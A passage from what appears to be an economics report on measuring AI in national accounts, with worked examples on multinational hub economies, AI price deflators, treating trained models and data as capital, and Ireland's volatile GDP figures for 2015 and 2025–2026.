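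Compute can also be either investment or a running cost. Training a new model counts as investment, as in Carpinelli and colleagues' example of OpenAI training one on Amazon's cloud, while answering customers' requests is a running cost. Outsiders rarely know the split, but *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) assumes that it is about half and half across the United States. If half of the hub's €42 compute charge went on training the model it owns, H's GDP would rise from €58 to €79 with no change in the total charge.

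These distinctions are also new in some of the underlying data. The IMF noted in 2023 that the balance-of-payments manual then in use did not distinguish licences lasting more than a year from shorter ones. A statistician who wants to know whether a royalty from an Irish subsidiary counts as investment may have to ask the company.

### A country that only uses AI

Most countries own no frontier model and host little of the computing, so AI enters their economies mainly as something local companies buy, often from a parent abroad. Suppose a foreign-owned subsidiary in such a country sells €200,000 of services a year and imports €100,000 of inputs, leaving €100,000 of value added. It pays its staff €60,000 for 2,400 hours of work, so value added per hour is €41.70. The parent then supplies an AI tool that saves the subsidiary €10,000 a year. The effect on productivity depends on both the parent's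 fee and what the tool saves.

If the tool saves €10,000 of imported inputs and the parent charges €10,000 for it, value added stays at €100,000 and productivity does not change. With no fee, value added rises to €110,000 and productivity by 10%. With a fee of €15,000, value added falls to €95,000 and productivity by 5%, even though the staff use the same tool with the same results.

| Parent's fee | Value added if AI saves imported inputs | Output per hour | Value added if AI saves 400 hours of work | Output per hour |
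|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | €100,000 | €41.70 | €100,000 | €41.70 |
| €0 | €110,000 | €45.80 (+10%) | €100,000 | €50.00 (+20%) |
| €10,000 | €100,000 | €41.70 (0%) | €90,000 | €45.00 (+8%) |
| €15,000 | €95,000 | €39.60 (−5%) | €85,000 | €42.50 (+2%) |

The two right-hand columns show what happens if the tool instead replaces 400 hours of paid work at €25 an hour. A fee equal to the saving cuts value added by 10% but leaves labour productivity 8% higher, because hours fall by more than value added. Such a fee can therefore hide all of AI's effect on labour productivity when the tool saves materials, but only part of it when the tool saves labour.

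Total factor productivity changes in the same way whichever input the tool saves. Staff receive 60% of value added, so a one-sixth cut in hours accounts for a fall in value added of about 10%. With no fee, total factor productivity rises by about 10%. A fee of €10,000 lowers value added by the same 10% and leaves total factor productivity flat, while a fee of €15,000 reduces it by about 5%. Total factor productivity therefore measures how much of the gain stays in the country after the parent has taken its share.

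Using GNI instead of GDP does not help the user country much. If the fee is zero, the extra €10,000 is profit that belongs to the foreign parent, so the country's GNI excludes it. When the tool saves materials, the subsidiary adds €60,000 to GNI in every row, which is its staff's pay.

The type of contract also affects measured productivity. Suppose the subsidiary pays €30,000 in advance for a three-year licence that qualifies as an asset, instead of €10,000 a year for a subscription. Its value added is €110,000 in each of the three years, and labour productivity looks 10% higher than under the subscription. Total factor productivity rises by less, since the licence counts as capital. Subtracting the licence's depreciation of €10,000 a year leaves net value added at €100,000, the same as under the subscription. A country whose companies switch from subscriptions to long licences could show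 a rise in productivity that comes entirely from the change in contracts.

### Price indices and real growth

All the figures above are in current prices. Statisticians remove price changes from official growth and productivity figures with a price index, or deflator. A wrong deflator can distort those figures even when every booking is right. If spending on an AI service rises from €100 to €150 and the index shows no change in price, measured real output grows by 50%. If the index shows that the price for the same quality has halved, it grows by 200%.

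Statisticians routinely hold quality constant when they measure computer prices. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) explains that the US consumer price index for computers fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018. The index tracked the price of a machine with the features of a standard 2005 computer, which few people still wanted, rather than the amount people actually paid for computers.

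The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles American GDP, has no official price data specific to AI. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) list the substitutes in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP*, including general producer and consumer price indices and some indices that the BEA builds from private data. They expect the choice of prices to substantially affect measured growth, especially for chips and servers. Brookings' *Counting AI* describes a common way for the statistics to miss quality improvements. When a software company adds AI features to an existing product without changing its price, a general software index records no change, so real output looks flat although the product does more.

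Korinek and McKelvey tried to measure how fast AI prices fall by following the cheapest model available at each level of performance on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models. The price per token, the unit of text that models process, fell by about 97% a year. Answers became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the cost of a comparable answer fell by only about 94%. By this measure, a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much AI output as it had a year earlier.

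They then calculated an "AI GDP" for the United States, which treats everything that AI computing produces as if it came from a separate country. In current prices it grew by about 145% in 2025, to $251 billion. After price adjustment, the same bookings show growth of 2,658%. If prices had fallen by 25% a year, which they regard as extreme by the usual standards of official statistics, the same bookings would show real growth of roughly 230%.

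Their figure measures capacity more than benefit. It relies on benchmark scores, and a model that scores twice as well on a test may not be twice as useful to an insurer. It also assumes that AI companies' profit margins have been stable. Korinek and McKelvey calculate that the quality gains would have added 2 percentage points to US real GDP growth in 2024 and 4 in 2025 if they had passed directly into final output. They call this an upper bound and do not claim that mismeasured AI is yet large enough to change the headline figures materially.

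In a hub economy, the deflator also affects which country records the growth. In the version of the first example where the hub only sells, suppose a better model doubles the service that the same compute delivers, while every payment stays the same. The household still pays €100 but gets twice as much service.

| Price index for the service | Price index for the royalty | A's real GDP (€) | H's real GDP (€) |
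|---|---|---|---|
| No change | No change | 77 | 38 |
| −50% | No change | 77 | 138 |
| −50% | −50% | 97 | 118 |

The first row leaves out the improvement. In the second, H gets the whole gain and appears to grow by 263%, although A's researchers built the better model. In the third, A gets part of the gain, because the royalty now pays for a model that is twice as good. Statisticians have no market price to show which price index suits the royalty, and each country's office chooses separately. If H's office halves the royalty's price and A's leaves it unchanged, €20 of growth appears in neither country, and if they make the opposite choices, it appears in both.

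In a country that only uses AI, a large quality adjustment has the opposite effect. Suppose the subsidiary with the AI tool pays the same €10,000 fee the following year, and its sales and other purchases do not change. If the statistics office decides that the tool has become twice as good, it must record €20,000 of imported AI at the previous year's prices. Real value added falls by 10%, and so does output per hour. This fall is correct if the tool could do twice as much for the subsidiary but the staff did not use the extra capability. It is wrong if the tool improved only at tasks the subsidiary did not need, such as solving mathematics problems.

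Applying the 94% price fall to the same fee would give €167,000 of imported AI. That is more than the subsidiary's value added, which would therefore become negative. Statistical offices that adopt steep deflators for AI producers will need some evidence of what customers gain before applying those deflators to customers' purchases.

An office makes the opposite mistake if it misses the improvement in both the AI company's output and the subsidiary's input. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) explains that errors in measuring the quality of outputs or inputs end up in total factor productivity. If the imported tool has improved in ways that help the subsidiary, but the office records the same amount of AI as before, the user country's measured total factor productivity rises and the AI company's productivity looks too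 low by a matching amount.

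## Counting trained models and data as capital

In the example of a hub that owns an AI model, the model's value was known and was assumed to fall by €10 a year. In practice, statisticians have to estimate both the value and the yearly loss. They also have to decide whether a trained model is an asset, what kind of asset it is and who owns it. These decisions affect the size of a country's measured capital stock, and so how much of its growth counts as productivity growth.

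### What kind of asset a model is

National accounts treat a product as a fixed asset if producers use it in production for more than a year. AI labs replace their leading models quickly, so some versions may not qualify. GPT-4 was in use long enough, since OpenAI launched it in March 2023 and removed it from ChatGPT in April 2025. Strictly, a version that lasts eight months is not a fixed asset, though its successor often reuses its data and code. A statistical office could reasonably treat a family of models as one long-lived program that each training run extends.

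The next choice is whether to classify a model as software, research or data. The 2025 SNA classes AI as software, and the UN's draft SNA chapter *Digitalisation* encourages countries to report it separately within the software total. Much of the work behind a model could also count as research. GDP is the same either way in the year of the spending, because both are investment. The classification matters later because statistical offices assume different lifetimes and use different price indices for software and research.

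The treatment of data changed more than the treatment of trained models. Under the 2008 edition of the System of National Accounts, a company that bought a database recorded an investment, but a company that gathered the same data with its own staff mostly recorded an expense. The 2025 edition counts both as investment if the data will be useful in production for more than a year.

A model's training data can be counted separately from the model or as part of its cost. The draft chapter generally values the data separately, because it could have other uses. However, a database that a lab builds solely to train one program and cannot reuse may be included in the cost of that program. A UN note on a forthcoming data handbook is stricter, and excludes the value of data from the cost of anything a company makes with it. This affects a hub economy when a group sells its Irish subsidiary a model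 but keeps the training data at home. Statisticians then need to know which of the two the price covers.

### Valuing a model at cost

Lange and Spiezia (2026) discuss valuing data by market price, expected income or cost, and a trained model can be valued in the same three ways. A market price requires a sale, and an income estimate requires a profit forecast that even the lab would struggle to make. For assets that companies make for themselves, statisticians therefore usually add up the costs: staff pay, purchased inputs, wear on equipment and a normal return on the capital involved. For research, the total includes projects that failed.

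Offices rarely see these costs directly. Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, explains how the BEA estimates them for data that organisations produce for their own use:

1. For each occupation, the BEA estimates the share of working time that goes into producing data, mainly from the skills that job advertisements mention. The share is 90% for data entry keyers, 60% for database administrators and 40% for data scientists. It reduces these shares to avoid counting research or software twice.
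2. It multiplies the shares by pay to get a labour cost for each industry.
3. It scales up the labour cost to cover equipment and purchased inputs, using the ratio of output to pay in data processing and computer programming.
4. It removes price changes, adds up investment over the years and subtracts depreciation to get a capital stock.

By this method, American investment in such data was $875 billion in 2024, up from $205 billion in 1997.

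The third step would work badly for a frontier lab, where compute can cost far more than staff. Suppose a lab pays €100 million to the people who train a model and €500 million for compute. With a scaling factor of 2, the estimated cost is €200 million, a third of the true €600 million. An office that asks the lab for its total research spending would come much closer, so classifying the model as software or as research can also change the recorded value.

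Costs are also a poor guide to quality. The BEA's price index for data follows wages, input prices and the average productivity of the two computing industries, and it rose from 86 in 1997 to 107 in 2024 (2017 = 100). Korinek and McKelvey estimated that the cost of a comparable AI answer fell 94% a year. A price index for models built the same way as the BEA's would miss nearly all of that fall, so real investment in models would look much too low.

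Even when a model's cost is measured accurately, it may be far from what a buyer would pay, because the buyer pays for future profits. A model that outperforms its rivals can be worth many times what it cost, while one released a month after a better competitor may be worth less than the electricity used to train it. The accounts record a model at cost while its maker keeps it, and at the sale price once the group sells it to a subsidiary.

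### A model that cost 1 and enters the books at 10

Suppose a lab in home country A spends €1 billion to train a model. A's accounts record the spending as investment, which adds €1 billion to its GDP. Before the model has lost any value, the lab sells it to its subsidiary in hub country H for €10 billion, a price that the tax authorities accept as the value of the expected profits.

| € billion | A | H | Both |
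|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | −10 | +10 | 0 |
| Exports less imports | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| Effect of the sale on GDP | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model in the capital stock before the sale | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model in the capital stock after the sale | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The model's recorded value rises tenfold although the file is the same. The extra €9 billion is a holding gain, an increase in the price of something that already exists, and A's statisticians should record it before the sale. If they instead subtract the €10 billion sale from a capital stock that still includes the model at €1 billion, A's capital falls by €9 billion too much. If their trade data include the export but their investment survey misses the sale, A's GDP jumps by €10 billion in a year when the lab produced nothing new.

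The sale price also raises H's GNI, which includes depreciation on foreign-owned assets. If the model loses a third of its value in the first year, depreciation is €3.3 billion at the sale price and €0.3 billion at cost. H's GNI is therefore €3 billion higher than if the group had sold the model at cost, although H's residents earn no more.

### Who owns the model, and when the new rules apply

All of this depends on H's statisticians accepting the subsidiary as the model's economic owner. In an IMF consultation on intellectual property inside multinationals, 93% of respondents agreed that ownership depends on the underlying arrangement and that statisticians should not apply a default. *Globalization*, the draft UN chapter that contains the ownership decision tree, still keeps its defaults, including the one that favours low-tax legal owners. According to a UN guidance note, some of the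 experts who worked on the question had reservations about this.

The draft chapter also considers the alternative of treating the subsidiaries that use the group's intellectual property as its owners, which would move a model's value closer to the people who work with it. The chapter recommends against this because statisticians would have to invent transfers whose nature, size and timing they do not know.

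The chapter recommends a separate heading for the income of low-tax owners, but the heading covers only special purpose entities, which have little physical presence and at most five employees. Microsoft Ireland Research has far more staff, so its royalties would fall outside the heading. The new rules will therefore make shell companies easier to see than the much larger Irish businesses that have real staff and hold the rights to a group's products.

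The United Nations Economic and Social Council adopted the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA) without a vote in June 2025. All countries are meant to apply it in 2029–2030, and *Implementing the updated 2025 SNA / BPM7* (Sanchez-Munez, 2026), a presentation by an IMF official, still gives those dates. Eurostat is revising the EU's version of the rules to match, according to EU Reporter. Until then, most countries' accounts will include AI models in software and research without showing them separately.

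The switch will disturb comparisons between countries. The $875 billion of American data investment was about 3% of US GDP in 2024. Statistical offices usually revise earlier years when they change the rules, which avoids a false jump in a country's own figures. But a country that adopts the new edition in 2029 will look richer and more productive relative to one that adopts it in 2031.

### What counting data does to US growth

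The BEA has already used past figures to test counting data as capital. In *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026) added companies' and governments' own data to the American growth accounts, which raised the contribution of information technology capital to annual growth by about a third.

| Contribution to annual US growth, 2002–2024 (percentage points) | Published | With own data counted |
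|---|---|---|
| Information technology capital | 0.380 | 0.513 |
| Other capital | 0.584 | 0.563 |
| Labour | 0.610 | 0.594 |
| Total factor productivity (TFP) | 0.629 | 0.605 |
| **GDP growth** | **2.203** | **2.275** |

Data capital contributed 0.153 points. Other assets and labour contributed slightly less than before because each now has a smaller share of income. GDP growth rose by 0.07 points, since producing data now counts as output, but capital's contribution rose by more. TFP growth therefore fell, which means some of the growth previously credited to better use of labour and machines came from uncounted data capital.

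Counting data as capital lowered TFP growth most in oil and gas extraction, computer systems design, computer manufacturing and publishing, where the researchers think uncounted data had been mistaken for productivity. It raised TFP growth in education, legal services and other labour-intensive services, because the newly counted output of data grew faster than the newly counted inputs.

These estimates cover all kinds of data, including customer records and insurance files as well as anything that feeds AI, so they do not measure AI's contribution. They also assume that data lasts five years. They are relevant to AI because one change to the list of assets changed technology capital's measured contribution to growth, a third of a percentage point, by a third, although the underlying US economy was the same. BEA (2026) attributes almost half of US growth since 1997 to capital, so the choice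 of which assets to count matters a good deal.

### How an imported model changes a hub's productivity

For a single new asset, the capital term in the growth-accounting formula simplifies to the annual cost of using the asset divided by the country's value added:

Capital's contribution to growth = annual cost of the new asset ÷ value added

Annual cost = value of the asset × (depreciation rate + rate of return)

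Suppose H has €100 billion of value added, 1 million workers and €300 billion of capital, or €300,000 per worker. The model arrives and earns €4 billion a year from customers abroad. Nobody in H works more or differently, but value added and labour productivity both rise by 4%. If the model enters the books at €10 billion, capital per worker rises by 3.3% to €310,000. If it enters at its cost of €1 billion, the rise is only 0.3%.

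Hours do not change, so TFP growth is the 4% growth in output minus capital's contribution, which depends on the price and the assumed life. The table uses a return of 6.7% a year and the BEA's rule for data, which sets the depreciation rate at 1.65 divided by the life in years.

| Model's value in H's books | Assumed life | Depreciation rate | Capital's contribution to growth (points) | TFP growth |
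|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not recorded | – | – | 0 | +4.0% |
| €1 billion | 5 years | 33% | 0.4 | +3.6% |
| €10 billion | 10 years | 16.5% | 2.3 | +1.7% |
| €10 billion | 5 years | 33% | 4.0 | 0% |
| €10 billion | 2 years | 82.5% | 8.9 | −4.9% |

The fourth row is the most sensible result, because H has acquired an expensive asset and earns a normal return on it. TFP can therefore be used to identify a booking change that looks like a boom in labour productivity. But this works only if the statistical office records the model, values it near its market value and assumes a realistic service life. A group that sells the model to its hub at a low price to reduce tax at home will also inflate the hub's TFP.

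Country A loses €4 billion of value added, but its accounts show a loss of only €0.4 billion of capital input because they held the model at cost. The remaining €3.6 billion looks like a fall in TFP. The two countries' combined measured TFP also falls, because the same model now counts as ten times as much capital.

A short assumed life also makes the capital stock shrink faster. If H buys no replacement, after one year the model adds €8,350 to capital per worker with a ten-year life, €6,700 with a five-year life and €1,750 with a two-year life. If the model still earns €4 billion in its second year, H's TFP grows by 0.4%, 1.3% or 7.1% respectively, because the same income now comes from less measured capital. With the two-year life, TFP falls by 4.9% and then more than recovers, although nothing has happened in H except depreciation.

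There is little agreement on the right service life for these assets. The UN draft describes a long life as appropriate for AI programs that improve through use, since they can get better at no cost while other assets wear out. In an earlier UN guidance note, data assets are expected to have quite short lives. For frontier models, competition probably matters more than learning. A model can work as well as ever and still lose most of its value when a rival releases a better one, so a life of two years seems more realistic than ten.

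### The productivity J-curve

Real investment in AI can also make measured productivity fall and then rise, tracing a J shape over time. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain why in their 2021 paper *The Productivity J-Curve*. Companies benefit from technologies such as AI only after they redesign work, retrain staff and build new processes, and national accounts count little of this effort as investment. At first, the staff time counts as an input but what the staff build does not count as output, so measured productivity growth is too low. Later, the new processes raise output but do not count as capital, so measured productivity growth is too high.

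The size of the error depends on how fast the uncounted investment and the uncounted capital are growing:

Error in measured TFP growth ≈ contribution of uncounted capital − contribution of uncounted investment

Early on, investment grows quickly from almost nothing while there is little capital to use, so the error in measured productivity is negative. It turns positive once the capital is large and investment has levelled off. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the method to computer hardware and software in the United States. Counting the related intangible investment made the level of TFP at the end of 2017 15.9% higher than in the official figures. The BEA's results for data fit the same pattern, with measured productivity too high in industries that had already built up data and too low in some that were still building it.

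A multinational could split this curve between two countries. Suppose a business in country A and another in country H each start with value added of €100 million. For two years, staff in A whose work is worth €10 million a year stop serving customers to build an AI system and the procedures for using it, but the accounts don't record this investment. From the third year, the staff return to their old work and the system earns €15 million a year.

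| Measured value added (€ million) | Before | Years 1 and 2 | From year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the system stays there | 100 | 90 | 115 |
| A, if the group moves the system to H | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| H, if the group moves the system there | 100 | 100 | 115 |

If the system moves at the end of the second year, the productivity dip appears in A and the gain appears in H. An economist looking only at A would conclude that AI disrupted the business for two years and then did nothing, while one looking only at H would see productivity rise with no investment before it. This split is an inference from the J-curve model and the ownership rules. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the model to one country and did not test for the split.

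The sale does not correct A's GDP figures. If A's statisticians treat it as the sale of an existing asset, A's GDP never includes the two years of work. If they treat it as new output, the whole price enters A's GDP in one year, including any value above what the work cost.

The productivity dip and recovery are most likely to appear in different countries when a multinational group has built something it can store as files or documents, such as model weights, code, training data or written procedures. A hospital's new way of organising its wards stays with the hospital, so both the dip and the recovery should appear in the same country. Many of the investments that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson describe also stay with the organisation that makes them. National statistics should therefore show the dip and recovery more completely for companies that use AI than for companies that develop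 it.

In a middle case, a subsidiary's staff spend months correcting an AI tool's mistakes, and the parent uses the corrections to improve the tool for the whole group. If the parent pays nothing for the corrections, the subsidiary's country loses the working time and the parent owns the improvement.

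## Testing whether a jump in a hub economy is real

Output per hour in a hub economy may jump because staff are producing more, perhaps with AI, or because multinationals have changed how they book their output. Sometimes only the timing has changed, as when factories ship goods early to avoid a tariff. Published statistics allow six checks, which work best in this order.

| Check | Sign of a booking change | Why the sign can mislead |
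|---|---|---|
| 1. Hours and pay | Output jumps while hours and pay barely move | AI that does the work of staff produces the same pattern |
| 2. Imports of intellectual property | They rise by about as much as investment | They miss a transfer from an earlier year, or a whole company that moves its residence |
| 3. Profit outflows | They absorb most of the extra output | Foreign owners also collect the profit from real gains |
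| 4. Number of firms | A few firms account for the change | One new factory could do the same |
| 5. Revisions | Estimates move by more than the effect in question | Revisions reveal uncertainty but not its cause |
| 6. Physical activity | Shipments, electricity use, buildings and staff numbers stay the same | Software leaves few physical traces |

Checking hours and pay first quickly rules out the ordinary explanation, that more people worked, but it can't separate AI from a booking change. Imports of intellectual property are better for telling those two apart, since a company that makes its existing staff more productive has no reason to import a matching amount of intellectual property in the same year. The number of firms behind the jump also matters because any company can buy AI tools. If AI were raising productivity across a country, some of the gain should appear in banks, law firms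 and shops as well as in a few exporters.

### Ireland in 2015

On 12 July 2016, Ireland's Central Statistics Office (CSO) reported that GDP had grown by 26.3% in 2015, up from its March estimate of 7.8%. Later revisions reduced the figure only slightly. Khder and colleagues (2020) use 25.6%. The CSO's current series, in *Gross Value Added by Activity* (2026), shows growth of 22.5% in value added, which excludes taxes on products.

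RTÉ (2016), the Irish public broadcaster, reported that employment had not risen significantly. In the CSO series, real value added rose by 78% in multinational-dominated sectors, from €63.6 billion to €113.5 billion, and by 4.9% in all other sectors together. Replacing the March estimate with the July one raised measured labour productivity by about 17%, because the figure for hours worked did not change.

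Checking imports of intellectual property would have caught only part of the change. The CSO's explanation, quoted in The Independent, included new aircraft, imports of individual assets and "reclassifications of entire balance sheets". When a whole company becomes resident in Ireland, statisticians add its assets to the Irish balance sheet without recording a purchase, so neither investment nor imports rises. A fall in royalty payments is another clue. A minister told the Irish parliament in July 2016 that moving patents to Ireland reduces royalty imports and so increases GDP.

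Profit outflows were misleading in 2015. Ireland's gross national product (GNP), which is almost the same as GNI, rose by 18.7%, so most of the extra output seemed to stay with residents. But much of that output was depreciation on the relocated assets, which inflates both GNP and GNI. Connolly (2017), a paper by a CSO statistician on the unintended consequences of the rules, reviews this depreciation.

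The other checks pointed clearly to a booking change. Eurostat's *Irish GDP revision* (2016) accepted the new figure as plausible and attributed it mainly to the relocation of "a limited number of big economic operators". Khder and colleagues valued the relocated assets, mostly existing research and software, at €300 billion, more than Ireland's GDP for the year, and found no matching increase in physical capital. Other countries' statistics did not appear to show a corresponding fall in output.

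The transfer's effect on measured TFP depends on how much the new assets cost to use. Ireland's GDP in 2014 was about €195 billion, so the extra 18.5 points of growth were worth about €36 billion, or 12% of the €300 billion in transferred assets. If depreciation and a normal return together came to more than 12% of the assets' value, capital accounts for the whole revision and measured TFP doesn't jump. Suppose the assets last ten years and the normal return is 6.7%. In the first year, they would cost about 17% of their value if they lose a tenth of their original value each year, or about 23% under the BEA's rule for data, which sets depreciation at 16.5% for a ten-year life. Measured TFP would fall in both cases. This rough calculation assumes that all the assets were in use for the whole year.

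Under older rules, Ireland's 2015 growth would have looked like an extraordinary rise in total factor productivity. The OECD's *Irish GDP up by 26 per cent in 2015* (2016) explains that earlier editions of the System of National Accounts would have given no information about the scale of the intangible capital. The OECD also thought it impossible for statisticians to adjust GDP for relocations of such capital, and advised readers to look at other aggregates as well.

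The 2015 jump was permanent. Multinational-dominated sectors produced €114.6 billion in 2016 and €291.3 billion in 2025, in 2024 prices. An economist comparing Irish productivity before and after 2015 therefore needs to treat the two periods as separate series, or the transfer will obscure any later effect of AI.

### The 8% growth of 2025

Ireland recorded another boom in 2025, but the estimates changed a great deal between March and July 2026. The March figures came from the CSO's *Quarterly National Accounts and International Accounts Quarter 4 2025* (2026) and related tables, and the July figures came from the annual accounts.

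| Real growth in 2025 | March 2026 estimate | July 2026 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 12.3% | 8.0% |
| GNP | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Multinational-dominated sectors | 25.1% | 14.5% |
| Industry, excluding construction | 29.1% | 11.9% |
| Information and communication | 11.5% | 14.8% |
| Domestic sectors | 0.9% | 2.2% |
| Investment | 39.8% | 31.5% |

Someone looking for AI's effect in the March figures would have seen a boom in factories. By July, revised figures showed that information and communication had grown faster than industry. The 17-point revision to industry's growth was larger than the information and communication sector's total growth.

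Pay did not keep up with output. The CSO's *GDP by Incomes* (2026) shows that employees' pay outside farming grew by 4.3% in 2025, while companies' domestic trading profits grew by 20.8%. In information and communication, pay after inflation fell from €14.2 billion to €13.9 billion, according to the CSO figures from March.

Investment rose mainly because companies bought intangible assets. The CSO's *Investment* puts spending on research and development at €64.0 billion, or 45% of fixed investment, and much of this was imported intellectual property. In the March figures, investment grew by only 10.9% excluding the items that the CSO removes as effects of globalisation. The country's current account surplus fell by €47.5 billion, and the CSO attributed much of the fall to trade in intellectual property.

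Multinationals' profit outflows to foreign owners rose by €45.8 billion, more than the whole increase in Irish GDP, which was about €41 billion in current prices. The GDP estimate is based on the 8.0% real growth and 0.7% fall in the GDP price index reported in the CSO's *Key Findings* (2026).

A few companies also drove the headline figure. In *Irish growth hangs on foreign direct investment*, McNamara attributes it to "a small number of very large multinationals", and Gulf Times reports that three firms pay almost half of Ireland's corporation tax. In July 2026 the CSO had to republish some detailed industry tables because the originals did not hide enough data. Statisticians usually hide data when readers could otherwise work out an individual company's figures.

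2025 resembles 2015, except that Irish factories did increase their production and exports in 2025. The volume of goods exports rose by 15.4%, and output in the group of industries that includes chemicals rose by 26.5%.

### Medicines, tariffs and the 2025 jump

Most of the jump in the 2025 figures came from medicines. Drug companies rushed exports to the United States before President Trump's threatened tariffs took effect. RTÉ (2025) reported that in the first half of the year, GDP was 18.5% higher than a year earlier, exports were 40% higher and pay was 1.4% higher.

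Shipping goods early from a warehouse does not add to GDP, because GDP already included the goods when they were made. Exports rise and stocks fall by the same amount. The CSO recorded a fall in stocks of about €4.9 billion in the first quarter of 2025, so companies shipped some goods from stock. GDP still rose by 7.7% that quarter on the March 2026 estimate. The rest of the surge must have come from extra production, or from goods being valued more highly when sold than when in stock.

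The surge had reversed by the end of the year. Medicine exports in the fourth quarter were €8.3 billion lower than a year before, according to the CSO. In The Anglo-Celt's *‘Big fall’ in GDP but ‘positive signs’ in domestic economy, says CSO*, Chris Sibley, who is in charge of the CSO's national accounts, described the sharp drop in GDP that followed in early 2026 as an "unwinding" of the earlier activity.

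Some of the growth in medicines may last. The economist David McNamara, quoted in The Irish Times' *Irish economy contracts by 0.3% as multinational export surge unwinds* (2025), expected rising global demand for certain drugs to support Irish exports. That demand is real, but it isn't evidence about AI.

Industry, mostly medicines, contributed about 3.8 points of the 8.1% growth in real value added in 2025. Information and communication contributed about 3.1 points, and everything else a little over 1 point. AI could explain at most some of the growth in information and communication, so it can't account for most of the 2025 jump.

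### Quarterly estimates in 2026

The first estimates for recent quarters were far from the later ones.

| Quarter-on-quarter GDP growth | First estimate | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | −0.6% | −3.8% (March 2026) |
| First quarter of 2026 | −2.0% | −12.1% (June), −7.0% (July), −7.8% (September) |
| Second quarter of 2026 | +3.9% | +10.2% (September) |

The September figures come from Alliance News' *Ireland quarterly economic growth upwardly revised* (2026) and Claffey's *Domestic economy grows 3.1% in first six months of the year* (2026). The first revision moved the estimate by 6.5 points on average, far more than AI could plausibly change a country's output in one quarter.

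The CSO bases its preliminary estimates mostly on what companies produce. The fuller estimates a month or so later also use data on spending, including trade. The extra data can change the estimates a lot, because one multinational group can change its exports or its purchases of intellectual property by billions of euros.

The domestic economy was much steadier. In the first quarter of 2026, according to the July estimate, output fell by 12.0% in industry and 2.0% in information and communication, but household spending rose by 0.8%. In the second quarter, GDP rose by 10.2% while the domestic economy contracted. GDP was still 0.4% below its level a year earlier, according to Alliance News. The second-quarter rise was mostly a recovery from the slump before it, so it is poor evidence of an AI boom.

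The preliminary estimate of Irish GDP growth in the third quarter of 2026 was 5.5%, which The Irish Times' *Irish economy grows by 5.5% in GDP terms in third quarter* (2026) attributed to multinational exports. The CSO published fuller results on 4 December in *Quarterly National Accounts and International Accounts Quarter 3 2026* (2026). According to The Irish Times' *GDP continues to rise, but pace of economic growth begins to slow* (2026), exports rose by 2.2%, or €5.3 billion, and imports by 3.1%, or €5.5 billion, so the trade balance hardly changed. Pay and household spending rose moderately.

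### How much could be AI?

AI subscriptions, cloud services and software licences would appear in the information and communication sector, which kept growing after the medicine surge faded. In the fourth quarter of 2025, Irish services exports were €10.2 billion higher than a year earlier, and the CSO identified information and communication as the main source of GDP growth. The sector also led growth in the preliminary estimate for the second quarter of 2026, according to Trading Economics' *Ireland's Economy Contracts Less than Initially Thought* (2026).

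Irish staff using AI to do more work could explain only a small part of this. The sector's value added rose by about €15 billion in 2025 in current prices, and its payroll was about €14 billion. If AI made every employee 10% more productive, the extra work, valued at their pay, would be worth €1.4 billion, or a little over 1 point of the sector's 14.8% growth. At that valuation, staff would have had to double their output to account for the whole increase, though some engineers' work is worth far more than their pay.

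New sales by AI labs are also too small to explain the sector's growth. OpenAI's worldwide revenue rose by about $9.3 billion in 2025, or roughly €8 billion. Even if all of that had passed through Dublin without any costs, it would explain little more than half of the growth. OpenAI's Irish company earned a cost-plus fee in 2024, and if the arrangement was the same in 2025, its contribution to Irish GDP was probably tiny. Anthropic was a much smaller business than OpenAI in 2025.

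That leaves the established technology groups, whose accounts do not separate AI from other products. Microsoft's Irish profit of $47.1 billion in the year to June 2025 equals about a third of the sector's value added, although the CSO may classify some of it elsewhere. A 10% rise in that profit would add nearly 4 percentage points to the sector's growth. The rise could come from AI tools, higher prices for Office or a change in what the Irish companies pay the rest of the group, and the national accounts would look the same in each case.

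Purchases of AI models are equally hard to find. If a group had transferred a model to Ireland in 2025, statisticians should have recorded it as investment in software or research. Ireland's software investment was only €6.8 billion, including ordinary programs. Its research investment was €64.0 billion, so a model worth several billion could easily be part of that total.

The transfers also affect output later. In *Institutional Sector Accounts Non-Financial* (2026), the CSO noted that imports of intellectual property had pushed investment to €40 billion in the third quarter of 2025, and expected those imports to raise value added in later quarters. Some of the growth in 2026 and 2027 will therefore reflect purchases made in 2025. A comparison of imports and investment within a single year will miss this effect, so the check on intellectual property should go back several years.

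Value added in the sector rose by 13.2% in current prices and 14.8% in real terms, which implies that the CSO's measure of its prices fell by about 1.4%. AI services are improving quickly, so such a small fall suggests either that they are still a small share of the sector's sales or that the price measure misses most of their improvement.

Published data can therefore show that most of the sector's growth did not come from more productive Irish staff, but can't show how much came from sales of AI. Measuring that would require the groups' sales by product and the royalties each Irish company pays. Companies report some of this information to the CSO, but confidentiality rules prevent the CSO from publishing figures for individual companies.

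### The euro area

Ireland's economy is large enough to change the euro area's growth figures. Eurostat first estimated that the euro area grew by 0.1% in the first quarter of 2026. After Ireland reported that its economy had shrunk by 12.1%, Eurostat revised the estimate to a 0.2% contraction, as Walsh (2026) reported in *Ireland’s economy shrank so much, it dragged the entire eurozone into reverse*. Without Ireland, the area grew by as much as 0.3%, according to Gulf Times.

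Ireland produces just under 4% of the euro area's GDP, so a 12.1% fall in Irish GDP subtracts almost 0.5 points from euro-area growth. The later Irish estimate of −7.0% subtracts less than 0.3 points, which would leave euro-area growth at about zero. The area's output appeared to shrink because of an Irish estimate that was replaced four weeks later.

Irish figures can also distort growth for the whole euro area. Walsh reported that Ireland accounted for about half of the euro area's growth in the first quarter of 2025. In the third quarter of 2026, Ireland's preliminary growth of 5.5% added about 0.2 percentage points to euro-area growth and helped it exceed forecasts, according to The Irish Times' *Ireland’s economy drives faster-than-expected euro zone growth* (2026).

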